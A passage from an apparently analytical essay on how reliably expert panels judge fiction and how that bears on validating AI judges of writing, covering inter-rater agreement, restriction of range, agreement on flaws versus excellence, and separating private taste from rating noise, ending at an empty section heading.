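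Kaufman and Baer (2012) review the research on raters in *Beyond New and Appropriate* and suggest "quasi-experts", people with some training in the field, as a possible compromise when experts are scarce. Kaufman and colleagues describe an earlier study that supports this, in which gifted high-school students with a strong interest in writing agreed well with one another and gave ratings that correlated significantly with those of experts. Researchers who use quasi-experts should still have a few professionals rate some of the same texts, since agreement in one genre may not carry over to another.

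Lay readers are most useful as a separate panel, because averaging their ratings with the editors' would hide which group's standard the judge follows. Both panels must read the same texts. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?*, Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues (2025) first asked literary scholars to rate very short stories by human writers, then ran a second experiment on stories by language models, with reading enthusiasts taking part. The stories changed along with the readers, so a difference between the two sets of ratings could come from either.

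### How the experts should rate

For *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) ran one of the more careful expert panels. They adapted the four dimensions of the Torrance test, which psychologists use to measure creative thinking, to finished stories. Eight writers and teachers proposed criteria, which the researchers turned into 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ending feels earned and whether the story avoids clichés.

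Ten different experts then applied the questions to 48 stories. Four taught creative writing at universities, two were literary agents, and four were writers with MFA degrees. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote the other 36 at similar length from one-sentence summaries of the *New Yorker* plots. Three experts read each story and justified every answer in writing.

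Kappa averaged 0.41 across the 14 questions and ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. Spangher and colleagues report 0.66 for theme and 0.44 for voice. When the researchers counted how many tests each story passed, the experts' totals correlated at 0.69. Adding up 14 answers cancels some of the error in each, much as using more experts does.

The choice of stories also raised the 0.69 considerably. Those from *The New Yorker* passed 84.7% of the tests, while the three models' stories passed between 9% and 30%. Two experts who only separated the magazine's stories from the rest would therefore agree well. Agreement could be much lower on the twelve magazine stories alone, which are the ones in the top range.

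Chakrabarty and colleagues also had the three models answer the same questions, and compared each answer with the experts' majority vote. On average, no model's answers correlated positively with the experts'. GPT-4 did best, with a kappa above 0.2 on only two of the 14 tests. Because the experts agreed moderately on the questions, their disagreements cannot explain scores near zero, and discernment failure is the better diagnosis. That diagnosis applies to those models with those prompts in 2023, and newer judges need their own tests.

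The experts in that study rated blind. The researchers shuffled the stories, removed the authors' names, told nobody how many stories came from models, and asked participants not to use search engines. These precautions are necessary because the name on a text affects how readers respond to it. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) examines this attribution bias in people and AI systems when they evaluate literary style.

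Removing the author's name may not hide whether a person or an AI wrote a story. The experts attributed more than 80% of the GPT stories to an AI, and the two raters in Ismayilzada's study identified the type of author correctly 94% of the time. An expert who dislikes machine writing can therefore mark it down without seeing a label. Researchers can ask experts to guess who wrote each story after rating it, then check whether they still agree about the stories they all attributed to people.

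Experts can either score each text or choose between two. Scoring 48 stories takes 48 judgments, while comparing every story with every other takes 1,128. But scores also depend on how strict each expert is, so a strict editor's 4 may be a generous editor's 6. Kaufman's poets largely avoided this problem because they were told to sort the poems into low, medium and high, then spread them roughly evenly over the six ratings. If all the poems were excellent, though, these instructions would force about a sixth of them into the lowest rating and so create some of the differences in ratings.

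Asking experts to choose between two texts keeps differences in their severity from affecting the results, since each expert applies the same standard to both texts. It also matches the task of a judge that picks the better of two. However, a choice doesn't record how large the difference was. A sensible compromise is to have experts score every text first and then pick the better text in each of a sample of close pairs, with the option to decline.

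Written reasons are worth the extra time because researchers can code them to see whether two editors who chose the same story did so for the same reasons. In *The human-authorship halo*, two people independently coded which criteria readers had mentioned in their explanations. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.7 for formal constraints, for word choice and sound, and for clarity.

The right number of experts depends on what the researchers want from them, but beyond ten, money is usually better spent on more stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $20 for each expert reading of a story. At that price, having 48 stories read would cost $2,880 with three experts, $9,600 with ten and $19,200 with twenty. If the experts agree about as well as Kaufman's poets, going from three to ten raises panel reliability from 0.59 to 0.83, while going from ten to twenty adds only 0.08.

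Using only three experts is especially risky when the aim is to find pairs that experts agree on. Suppose the profession is evenly divided over two stories. Three editors drawn at random will still vote unanimously a quarter of the time, so many pairs that divide the profession will look like agreed ones. A judge that contradicts three unanimous editors might therefore not be mistaken. Five editors would be unanimous once in 16 times, and ten only once in 512.

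### Whether experts can fail together

Averaging cancels only the errors that differ from one expert to the next. If all the experts make the same error, the Spearman–Brown formula counts it as agreement, and adding more experts of the same kind raises the panel's estimated reliability without correcting that error.

Kaufman and colleagues recruited their ten poets through a website for alumni of a poetry workshop. Suppose that 11 of the 33 shared parts in each poet's ratings came from a taste acquired at the workshop. The panel reliability would still be 0.83. But ten equally consistent poets from a different school, with their own shared taste, would have only the other 22 parts in common with the first panel, so the two panels' averages would correlate at 22/39.7, or 0.55. Researchers can detect such a difference in taste by recruiting experts from several backgrounds and comparing agreement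 within each group with agreement between groups.

The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize shows how much a panel and its critics can disagree about the same prose. The prize had 7,806 entries, and "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean region. The region's judge, Sharma Taylor, called its language "sublime" and "precise yet richly evocative", according to KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI*.

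A critic in the New Statesman thought that the story's similes "do not really make sense", citing "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". Another critic, in The Straits Times' *AI stories aren’t inevitably ‘not art’*, quoted the description of a woman as "big in the way of women who never apologise to furniture". He called such phrases nonsensical and asked whether a human had really judged the story.

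Much of the public argument was about whether AI had written the story, an allegation that is unproven and that Nazir denies. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports that the Commonwealth Foundation, which awards the prize, examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents and concluded that AI had not been used. The disagreement about whether the similes are good remains, regardless of who wrote them.

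We can't tell whether the judges failed together. They went on to name the story the overall winner, and Arts Lounge NYC's *Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) quotes their joint description of it as "original, poetic, and deeply moving". But a joint statement doesn't show how many of them would have chosen the story independently, and by then they were defending a regional choice they had already made in public.

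The critics are even weaker evidence. They wrote because they disliked the story, and readers who enjoyed it had less reason to write. Some also read it with its authorship in mind. The New Statesman's critic writes that he was certain within a few sentences that he was reading GPT. If readers mark down prose they believe a machine wrote, his verdict on the similes was not independent of that belief.

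Readers new to the dispute could settle part of it. Researchers could mix the disputed similes with others from earlier prize-winning stories, remove the names, and privately ask each reader what each image conveys about the character. They should recruit readers from the Caribbean and elsewhere, in case a phrase that puzzles a London critic is clear to someone who knows the setting. If the readers give similar answers, the critics were wrong to call the phrases nonsense. The critics have a better case if every reader invents a different meaning, but that wouldn't prove them right, since a poet may value an image precisely because it resists paraphrase.

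## Checking whether experts agree more on flaws than on excellence

Editors often say that they agree about bad writing and argue only about good writing. If so, experts should agree much more when some of the texts are bad than when all of them are good. Measured agreement does usually fall among good texts, but it could fall for two different reasons.

Experts may share standards for flaws but not for excellence (the flaw–excellence asymmetry). For example, they may all mark down a story whose plot contradicts itself, but once nothing is wrong, one expert rewards compression and another rewards voice. Alternatively, experts may read good texts just as they read bad ones, but good texts differ less in quality (which statisticians call restriction of range), so the usual differences between readers outweigh the small differences between texts.

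The two accounts lead to different conclusions about a judge that stalls in the top range. If restriction of range is the whole explanation, excellent stories have a shared order that a large enough panel could find, and it is fair to mark a judge down for missing it. If experts' standards diverge, a larger panel mostly measures their disagreement more precisely.

### Restriction of range

Suppose a group of experts rates stories ranging from hopeless to superb. The stories' average ratings have a variance of 4, and the experts' individual ratings of any one story scatter around its average with a variance of 2. Differences between stories account for 4 / (4 + 2) of the total variance, so the intraclass correlation is 0.67. Now the same experts rate only the best stories, whose averages have a variance of 0.25. If their individual ratings scatter as much as before, the intraclass correlation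 is 0.25 / (0.25 + 2), or 0.11.

| | Whole range | Top texts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between texts | 4 | 0.25 |
| Variance between raters of one text | 2 | 2 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Chance that two experts order a random pair the same way | 73% | 54% |

The raters behave the same way in both columns, where two experts' ratings of the same story typically differ by about two points. In the top range, that gap is far larger than the differences between stories. Alpha can therefore fall from about 0.72 to 0.07 when researchers keep only close pairs of stories, so even a fall that large does not show that the experts' standards diverge.

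If experts agree more on flaws than on excellence, the variance between raters should be higher among the top texts. Researchers can check this if they report the two variances separately and not just the coefficient. The check is imperfect because ratings have little room to vary near the end of a scale. If everyone else rates a story 6 out of 6, an expert who likes it even more can't rate it higher.

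Grant proposals show how strong the effect can be, because funding agencies collect scores for rejected proposals as well as successful ones. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) analysed 2,076 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), most of which had three reviewers. Single-rater reliability was 0.34, about the same as for Diederich's readers and Kaufman's poets. When they ranked the applications by average score and recalculated reliability for the top portion alone, it was exactly zero for any portion smaller than the best 69%.

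They were responding to a 2018 study by Pier and colleagues, in which reviewers scored 25 proposals that NIH had already funded, roughly the top 18%. Reliability was zero, with a 95% interval up to 0.14, and other researchers have cited the result as proof that peer review is completely arbitrary. Restriction of range explains much of the low reliability. If quality follows a bell curve and NIH picks the best 18% without error, reliability should fall from 0.34 to about 0.10, which is inside the interval. If NIH instead picks them by the average of three ordinary reviewers, some weaker proposals get through, the range is wider, and reliability should be about 0.21. That is outside the interval, so restriction of range may not account for all of the missing agreement.

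Erosheva and colleagues used the same scores to select the top proposals and to measure agreement on them, so the zeros they found need similar care. Selecting by average score narrows the spread of the averages but leaves reviewers' disagreements about each proposal as large as before. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the top half by true quality would have a reliability of 0.16, while the top half by the reviewers' averages would have an estimated reliability of zero. Studies of the top range should therefore select texts with one set of ratings and measure agreement with another.

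One detail in the NIH data may be a sign that reviewers agree more about weak applications than about strong ones. When the researchers kept only the worst applications, reliability stayed at zero up to about 45% of the pool, compared with 69% for the best. If quality and error both followed a bell curve, the two thresholds would be equal, between 55% and 60%. The gap could also arise because weak applications vary more in quality than strong ones, or because reviewers gave the best possible score freely but were reluctant to give the worst.

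Erosheva and colleagues recommend against estimating reliability from a restricted sample. That makes sense for someone who wants to know whether reviewers are competent, but someone who needs a judge for prize-level stories has to know how well experts can rank those stories. The low coefficient from a restricted sample correctly measures this, though it doesn't show why agreement is low. Statistical corrections for restriction of range don't help here, because they assume that raters' scores scatter equally at every level of quality, which is false if experts agree more on flaws than on excellence.

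### Agreement on what experts can check

The most direct recent evidence for the asymmetry comes from design. For *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 judgments from 28 creative professionals on AI-generated landing pages, desktop apps, ad images, brand images and product videos. None of these is a writing task, and words matter mainly as headlines or labels that have to be legible. The professionals compared four models' outputs in pairs, rated each output from 1 to 5 for prompt adherence, usability and visual appeal, and explained their choices.

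The experts agreed more about prompt adherence than about visual appeal. They also agreed readily about illegible text and broken layouts, but relied more on personal preference when choosing among technically competent outputs. One brand designer wrote that all four images in a set were usable and that some simply had more "sense of life".

The researchers also measured agreement at three stages of a project, from first ideas to final refinement. They used Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement among evaluators' rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). For landing pages, agreement fell from 0.484 at the first stage to 0.333 at the last, by which time all four models were producing acceptable pages. We would expect this drop if experts agree more on flaws than on excellence. For ad images, however, agreement rose from 0.345 to 0.549. Hopkins and colleagues explain the rise by noting that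 evaluators' comments increasingly concerned checkable matters such as typography.

Restriction of range could explain both trends. The landing pages' average ratings ran from 3.0 to 4.2 at the first stage and only from 3.9 to 4.4 at the last. The ad images' range widened from 2.9–3.5 to 3.0–4.2. In both domains, the evaluators agreed more when the outputs' average ratings were further apart.

But that doesn't prove restriction of range either, because a narrow spread in average ratings can be a result of disagreement as well as a cause. When evaluators disagree, their high and low ratings cancel out and the averages bunch together. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need to measure how far apart the outputs are without using the same ratings.

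### Agreement on rejection

Peer review provides larger samples, though of scientific papers rather than literature. In *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, Cicchetti (1993) compared the recommendations of two reviewers of the same manuscript. When one reviewer recommended acceptance, the other agreed 44–66% of the time, depending on the journal. When one recommended rejection, the other agreed 70–78% of the time. Reviewers therefore seem better at recognizing bad papers than good ones.

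Demorest, in a commentary published with Cicchetti's article, showed that the difference disappears after a correction for chance. At the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*, reviewers recommended acceptance 35% of the time. Two reviewers who made recommendations at random at that rate would agree on 35% of acceptances and 65% of rejections. The actual figures were 44% and 70%. Kappa is therefore:

- for acceptance, (0.44 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.14
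- for rejection, (0.70 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.14

The two values must be equal when there are only two possible verdicts. When two reviewers disagree, one has accepted the paper and the other has rejected it, so every disagreement counts equally against both verdicts. Cicchetti conceded this in his reply.

The same correction applies to experiments in which a conference sends the same papers to two separate committees, as the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has done. If both committees accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 75% of rejections and 25% of acceptances. Results from these experiments can show how arbitrary the committees' decisions are, but not whether committees are better at spotting weak papers than strong ones.

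Data with three or more verdicts can reveal a real difference between agreement on rejection and agreement on acceptance, but the evidence is mixed. Cicchetti reports recommendations in six categories for 866 submissions to a medical journal. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.44 for outright rejection and between 0.27 and 0.33 for the three grades of acceptance. This is the best evidence from peer review that experts agree more on flaws than on excellence. But Demorest's figures for *American Psychologist*, which used five categories, show almost no difference, with 0.52 for outright rejection and 0.51 for acceptance as is.

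Cicchetti counts agreement as useful only if it reaches 70% before correction for chance and 0.40 after it. At both journals, only outright rejection meets both requirements. But the 70% requirement favours whichever verdict reviewers give most often. Half of the recommendations at *American Psychologist* were outright rejections, so chance alone would produce 50% agreement on that verdict, compared with about 10% on acceptance as is.

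Success rates may also explain why the pattern differs between fields. Kiesler argued in another commentary on Cicchetti's article that the natural and behavioural sciences would look alike if they accepted the same share of submissions. Cicchetti replied that he could not follow the argument, but Demorest's arithmetic supports it for uncorrected percentages, because a journal that accepts most papers will show more raw agreement on acceptance. Cicchetti also mentions suggestive data from American Heart Association grants, where reviewers seemed to agree most on the top-graded proposals.

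Cicchetti also cites two experiments with resubmitted papers to argue that rejections are easier to reproduce than acceptances. Peters and Ceci sent 12 published psychology articles back to journals under invented names and less prestigious affiliations. Only three were recognized, and 16 of the 18 referees and editors recommended rejection. Smigel and Ross sent eight previously rejected papers to new referees, and both referees rejected seven of them. But journals that reject nearly everything would produce both results even if their referees couldn't tell good papers from bad. The less prestigious affiliations may also have lowered the referees' opinions in Peters and Ceci's experiment.

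Another experiment that Cicchetti describes is an extreme case of restriction of range. Mahoney sent 75 referees manuscripts that had identical introductions and methods sections but different results. The reliability of the referees' ratings of the methods' adequacy was 0.03. Because every manuscript had the same methods, we can't tell from this figure whether referees can recognize good ones.

### Agreement about essays and "slop"

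The Korean essay study, *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, seems at first to support the asymmetry. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean scored six student essays and 24 by four models on a 100-point rubric. All three gave the student essays a lower average than any model's essays, but they ranked the models differently.

The sizes of the gaps suggest a simpler explanation, restriction of range. The models' essays averaged 18 points more than the students', while the best and worst models were only about eight points apart. All three readers agreed on the larger differences between models, placing GPT-4o and Qwen2 above Solar and Llama 3.1. They disagreed about which model came first within each of those pairs, where the gap was usually much smaller.

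The procedure may also partly explain why the readers shared a preference for the models' essays. They had built the rubric together after seeing which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed the source of each new essay as they scored it. They may have agreed partly because they had the same idea of what a student essay looks like.

The results for individual criteria fit the asymmetry even less well. If experts agreed on flaws, they should have agreed about unnatural Korean phrasing, such as sentences that read like a translation. The rubric treats this as a fault and gives either five points or none. Yet single-rater reliability for this criterion was 0.091, the lowest the study reports, below even the two creativity criteria. One reader gave every model a higher average for natural phrasing than the students received, while another gave every model a lower one.

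Stronger evidence against the asymmetry comes from professionals' judgments of whole texts. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) hired professional copy-editors to read news articles and short answers to search queries. Before marking any details, three of them said whether they perceived each text as "slop", a popular term for low-quality AI-generated writing. On the 55 texts that all three read, kappa for the three pairs was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, which means they agreed on which texts were slop about as often as chance would predict.

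Shaib and colleagues warn that kappa looks low because the copy-editors applied the label to only 36% of texts on average, but that split isn't very lopsided. Two people who each applied the label at random to 36% of texts would agree on 54% of them, which leaves plenty of room for higher agreement. Agreement was also only poor to fair on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that uneven labels distort less. They report better agreement, fair to moderate, on the news articles alone.

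The result counts against the broad claim that experts recognize bad writing when they see it, but it has two other possible explanations. "Slop" is a new word, and the copy-editors may have disagreed about its meaning rather than about the texts. Restriction of range may also apply at the bottom of the scale, because all the texts were fluent articles and answers, some by human journalists, and perhaps none were as bad as the worst unsolicited stories a magazine receives.

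The copy-editors agreed more when they marked faulty passages. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one marked overlapped with passages that another had marked. This measure doesn't correct for chance, and people who mark a lot of text will overlap anyway. Agreement on the type of fault, measured by AC1, was 0.75 for factual errors but only 0.24 for tone. As in Hopkins's study, agreement was higher on things that people can check.

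### Why flaws might still be easier

Even if restriction of range explains most of the fall in agreement, there are good reasons to expect experts to agree somewhat more on flaws than on excellence. Many flaws are local, so an editor can point to the sentence at fault, such as one in which a character who died in an earlier chapter speaks. The force of an ending may depend on everything before it, so two editors who admire it have no single line to compare.

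Many flaws also have names, such as cliché, dangling modifier and shift in viewpoint, so editors who have learned to look for them share something like a checklist. But Spangher and colleagues cite research in several creative fields in which experts agreed without being able to state the criteria they shared. They also point out that scientific reviewers have used explicit criteria to justify an overall impression they had already formed. And the students in the Korean study had a name for unnatural phrasing but still disagreed about where it occurred.

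The most persuasive reason is that some flaws are faults by every standard. An editor who likes spare prose and one who likes ornate prose disagree about how much description a story needs, but both would object if a character who had died answered the telephone in a later scene without explanation. So if schools of taste share minimum requirements but have different ideals beyond them, experts will agree about texts that fall short of the requirements and disagree about texts that meet them.

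The problem with this argument is that people tend to call something a flaw when nearly everyone objects to it and a matter of style when opinion is divided, which makes "experts agree on flaws" true by definition. A fair test therefore has to define the flaws before the experts judge the work. In Hopkins's study, one professional found an ad image "editorial and stylish" and another found it cheap-looking, and its usability ratings ran from 2 to 5. One saw its heaviness as a style and the other as a flaw. Critics and prize judges split in the same way over Jamir Nazir's similes. Repetition, which Shaib and colleagues list as a sign of slop, is usually a fault in a news report but can be the point of a refrain.

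Research in psychology suggests that restriction of range may be inherent in excellence. Alves, Koch and Unkelbach have found that good things resemble one another more than bad things do. They attribute this to good qualities often lying between two bad extremes. For example, a room can be too hot or too cold, and comfortable rooms are all at about the same temperature. If good stories are alike in this way, experts comparing them will always have smaller differences to judge by, however carefully researchers choose the sample.

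This probably doesn't apply to the best literature. In Ismayilzada's study, experts gave higher scores to stories that differed from the others. Two masterpieces can also be about equally good but completely different, such as a spare story and an ornate one. The gap in quality is small because large differences offset each other, and experts who weigh those differences even slightly differently will choose different winners. Restriction of range and diverging standards would then both contribute to the disagreement.

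### Matching flaws and excellences by size

An experiment could separate the two accounts by comparing flaws and excellences that make an equally large difference to a story. The researchers would start with competent stories and list the requirements that any publishable story must meet, such as a consistent plot and a steady viewpoint. Each pair would consist of an original story and an altered version of it. For a flaw pair, a writer would damage the story so that it broke one of the requirements. For an excellence pair, the writer would make sure the story still met them all and try to add something, such as a sharper image or a more surprising last line.

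The next step is to measure how much the two versions in each pair differ in quality. The researchers could ask a separate group of experts to rate the difference from barely noticeable to very large, without recording which version each expert prefers. They can't use the share of experts who prefer one version, because that share is the agreement they are trying to explain. They would then match each flaw pair with an excellence pair that has a similar difference in quality, and have new experts choose the better version in each pair.

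Suppose 90% of the new experts choose the same version in flaw pairs with a clear difference. Two experts picked at random would then agree 82% of the time. If agreement on the matched excellence pairs is also about 82%, restriction of range is enough to explain why agreement normally falls among good texts. If instead only 65% choose the same version, two experts would agree about 55% of the time. Experts would then be disagreeing over differences they consider just as large, which is what the asymmetry predicts. The experiment measures only whether experts choose the same version, so nobody has to decide whether the writer's additions are real improvements.

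The matching works only if experts mean the same thing by "large" for both kinds of pair, and they may not. A plot hole can seem enormous because it is embarrassing, even if one sentence would fix it. To check the matching, the researchers could ask some of the experts to choose again weeks later. If experts repeat their own choices equally often for both kinds of pair but agree with each other less on the excellence pairs, poor matching probably doesn't explain the lower agreement.

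The researchers should also vary how much of the story each change affects. Half of the flaws could be confined to one sentence, like a contradictory date, and half could run through the whole story, like a middle section that drags. Half of the excellences could be a single fine image, and half a gradual build-up of tension. Experts might agree about the date and the image but disagree about the slow middle and the build-up. In that case, experts agree on changes they can point to, whether good or bad, and a good judge should be able to correctly rank excellent stories that differ by a single sentence.

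## Separating taste from noise in expert ratings

An editor may give an excellent story 4 when her colleague gives it 8 because she generally marks strictly, wants something different from fiction, or was tired when she read it. All three lower the measured agreement between experts, but a strict marker can still rank the stories exactly as her colleague does. A low score that reflects the editor's taste will recur if she rates the story again next month, but one caused by tiredness probably won't. Until researchers know which of these causes is common among their experts, they can't tell whether a judge that disagrees with an expert is contradicting her lasting opinion or a score she wouldn't give again.

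### The parts of a rating

A simple model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = mean + shared quality + severity + private taste + occasion noise

The mean is the average of all the ratings. Shared quality is how far above or below that average experts in general rate a text, and severity is how high or low one expert tends to rate, whatever the text. Private taste is the part of a rating that is specific to one expert and one text and repeats when she rates that text again, while occasion noise is the part that doesn't repeat.

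Suppose the ratings of a set of stories average 6 out of 10. One story is slightly better than the rest (+0.5). The editor reading it is strict (−1), but she loves digressive narrators and this story has one (+2). She is also distracted that afternoon, which adds noise of −0.5, so she gives the story 7. A month later she rereads it on a better day, when the noise is +0.5, and gives it 8.

Researchers can estimate her severity by comparing her average rating with her colleagues' averages, and the story's shared quality by averaging all the experts' ratings of it. That leaves +1.5 of her first rating unexplained, which is the sum of her taste and that day's noise. Researchers can separate the two only if she rates the same story again. Adding more editors or stories doesn't help, because each new rating also mixes taste and noise.

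The model treats any stable difference between editors as private taste. A love of ornate prose counts even if half the panel shares it. Differences in how editors use the scale also count, so an editor who spreads her scores from 1 to 10 will appear to have stronger tastes than one who stays between 6 and 8. Researchers can rescale the editors' scores to a common spread before the analysis, and afterwards check whether the same editors keep departing from the average in the same direction.

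### Estimating the size of each part

Generalizability theory is the standard method for estimating how much each part varies. Brown, in *Multiple Views of L1 Writing Score Reliability*, traces it to a 1972 work by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam. Older test theory divides a score into a true score and a single random error. Generalizability theory further divides that error by source, as Brennan (1992) explains in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*.

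In his example, an invented investigator named Mary Smith has people write essays on several prompts and has several raters score every essay. The variance between writers is 0.25. Another 0.15 comes from writers doing better on some prompts than on others, 0.02 from some raters being stricter, and 0.04 from raters ranking the writers differently. A remainder of 0.12 is larger than the two rater terms combined. It includes a rater's particular liking for one essay and every source of error Smith didn't build into her study, such as the rater's mood that day. She can't separate that liking from the other error because each rater scored each essay only once.

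Some research on essay scoring has used one term for both taste and noise. *Reliability of Essay Rating and Score Adjustment* (1993), a report from the Educational Testing Service, models severity and a single quantity called rater inconsistency. Under that model, a reader with unusual but steady tastes would count as inconsistent. Cohen (2017), in *Estimating the Intra-Rater Reliability of Essay Raters*, notes that researchers usually infer a rater's agreement with himself from his agreement with other raters. That inference is safe only if the raters have no private taste.

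### Two panels with the same disagreement

In the earlier example, experts' ratings of top stories had a variance of 0.25 between stories and 2 between raters of the same story. Suppose the 2 consists of 0.5 from severity, 1.0 from private taste and 0.5 from occasion noise. Severity doesn't affect how an expert ranks the stories, so we can remove it, which leaves a total variance of 1.75.

Ratings from two different experts have only shared quality in common, so they correlate at 0.25 / 1.75, or about 0.14. If one expert rates the stories twice, her two sets of ratings also have her own taste in common. They correlate at 1.25 / 1.75, or about 0.71, which means these experts are consistent in their own ratings but differ from each other in taste.

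Swapping the variances of taste and noise leaves the total at 1.75 and the correlation between two experts at 0.14. But it lowers the correlation between an expert's ratings and her own repeat ratings to 0.75 / 1.75, or about 0.43.

| | Mostly taste | Mostly noise |
|---|---|---|
| Shared quality | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Severity | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Private taste | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Occasion noise | 0.5 | 1.0 |
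| Correlation between two experts | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Correlation of one expert with herself | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Pairs that two experts order the same way | 55% | 55% |
| Pairs that one expert orders the same way twice | 75% | 64% |

The percentages assume bell-shaped ratings. A researcher with one rating per expert per story would see identical data from the two panels and might conclude that both disagree about literature. But in the second panel, noise makes up two thirds of the disagreement left after removing severity. If each expert in that panel reread and rated the stories many times and averaged her scores, the correlation between two experts would rise towards 0.33. In the first panel it could never rise above 0.20, because more of the disagreement comes from taste, which rereading doesn't remove.

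In the second panel, private taste has twice the variance of shared quality, so the experts would still be far apart even if they read every piece with perfect attention. Stable disagreement can also come from a mistake. An editor who misses irony every time will look just as consistent as one who notices it and doesn't like it.

### What a repeat-rating study needs

The experts rate all the stories once. Some weeks later, each expert rates a subset again, in a new random order and without seeing their first scores. Mixing the repeated stories with new ones makes it less obvious that the researchers are testing consistency. Researchers should pick the subset at random. If they repeat only the stories with surprising scores, the second scores will tend to be closer to the average, and noise will look like a change of mind.

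To estimate the noise variance, researchers take the difference between an expert's two scores for the same story, square it, average over all the repeats, and halve the result, because each difference contains the noise of two readings. In the panel that is mostly taste, the average squared difference would be 1.0, so the noise variance would be 0.5. Researchers then subtract each expert's severity and compare different experts' scores for the same story in the same way. Here the average squared difference would be 3.0. Half of that is 1.5, the variance of taste and noise together, and subtracting the 0.5 for noise leaves 1.0 for private taste.

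Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $20 per reading. At that rate, it would cost $9,600 for ten experts to each read 48 stories, and another $3,200 for each of them to reread 16. With 160 repeat readings, the standard error of the noise variance is roughly 11% of its value, which is small enough to distinguish the two panels in the table.

If the aim were only to rank the stories, paying for more experts would be better than paying the same experts to read every story twice. Adding experts averages out both taste and noise, but second readings average out only noise. Generalizability theory predicts a planned panel's reliability by dividing the variance from each source of error by the number of times the plan samples that source. In the panel whose disagreement is mostly taste, ten experts who read each story once have a reliability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05), or 0.63. Five experts who read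 each story twice do the same amount of work, but their reliability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05), or 0.50.

Not every expert has to read every story. In *Calibration of Essay Readers*, Braun (1986) ran an experiment during actual test scoring to find out how much each source of variation contributed to unreliable essay scores. He used an incomplete block design, in which each reader gets a subset of the essays and the subsets overlap according to a plan.

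### Studies that have made the split

The best-known application of this method is to ratings of faces. Psychologists had long reported very high Cronbach's alphas for ratings of attractiveness and concluded that taste in faces is mostly shared. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, pointed out that neither a high alpha nor a moderate correlation between raters can show how much taste is shared. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.40, and each rater's first and second ratings of the same faces also correlate at only 0.40, then everything stable in their ratings is shared.

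In Hönekopp's first experiment, about 30 people rated 77 photographs of faces from 1 to 7, then rated them again a week later in a different order. Alpha was 0.95. Ratings from two different people correlated at about 0.40, and one person's ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.74. Differences between faces accounted for 34% of the total variance, private taste for 33%, severity for 13% and noise for 18%. Hönekopp's "beholder index" is private taste's share of the combined variance from private taste and shared quality. It was 0.49 in this experiment, so private and shared taste were about equally strong, and 0.44 in a third experiment with 100 students. The second experiment used faces and raters from three ethnic groups, and the index rose only to 0.56. In that experiment, the face with the best average came first for one rater and 30th of 60 for another.

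When he reanalysed the three experiments using only the faces with middling average scores, the variance between faces fell from 0.68 to 0.13, as expected from restriction of range. The variance of private taste barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.64, and the average index rose to 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the invented panel that is mostly taste. Real experts reading a narrow range of stories could therefore easily look like that panel without having unusual tastes. But his narrow set came from the middle of the scale, so it doesn't show whether private taste stays constant among the best faces, let alone the best stories.

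Hönekopp also found a reason not to discard severity altogether. People who gave higher average ratings tended to look at the faces for longer (correlations of 0.23 to 0.31), so they probably liked the faces more and weren't just using the scale differently. Counting severity as taste raises his index to between 0.57 and 0.65. Severity could also affect whether an editor publishes a story.

When a study reports only correlations, dividing the correlation between raters by a rater's correlation with himself gives the proportion of stable judgment that raters share. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports correlations of 0.79 between raters and 0.87 within them for judgments of gender, so about 91% of the stable part is shared. For dominance, the figures are 0.37 and 0.62, or about 60%. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* found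 a similar difference, with shared variance larger for simple, visible qualities such as masculinity and individual variance larger for complex ones such as trustworthiness, a group that surely includes literary merit.

Taste in art is more private than taste in faces. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), 95 women rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces. Private taste made up 75% of all taste for the artworks and 40% for the faces. The researchers told half the women to ignore their own taste and rate as other people would. This changed the ratings of the artworks less than those of the faces, perhaps because the women had little idea what others like in abstract art.

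Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, compared more kinds of image. People largely agreed about faces and landscapes but differed strongly over artworks and building interiors and exteriors. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors. They again agreed more about landscapes but were equally reliable about both, so the lower agreement on buildings came from differences in taste, not from noise due to less settled opinions.

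The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018) reports the same pattern in another task, in which participants pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourite images on the screen. Vessel suggests that people value similar features in faces and landscapes because judgments of them are more likely to affect daily decisions. If he is right, we should expect a lot of private taste in fiction, which is a product of culture, as buildings are. Training could counter this by teaching editors a common standard, as the higher agreement among readers with MFA degrees suggests.

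These percentages can't be assumed to hold for literature. A search found no study that separates taste from noise in experts' ratings of fiction or poetry. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* lists such research in other fields, the closest of which are technical writing and peer review. Researchers who want to know how much of their editors' disagreement is taste will have to ask the editors to reread and rate the same pieces.

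### Memory, fatigue and changes of mind

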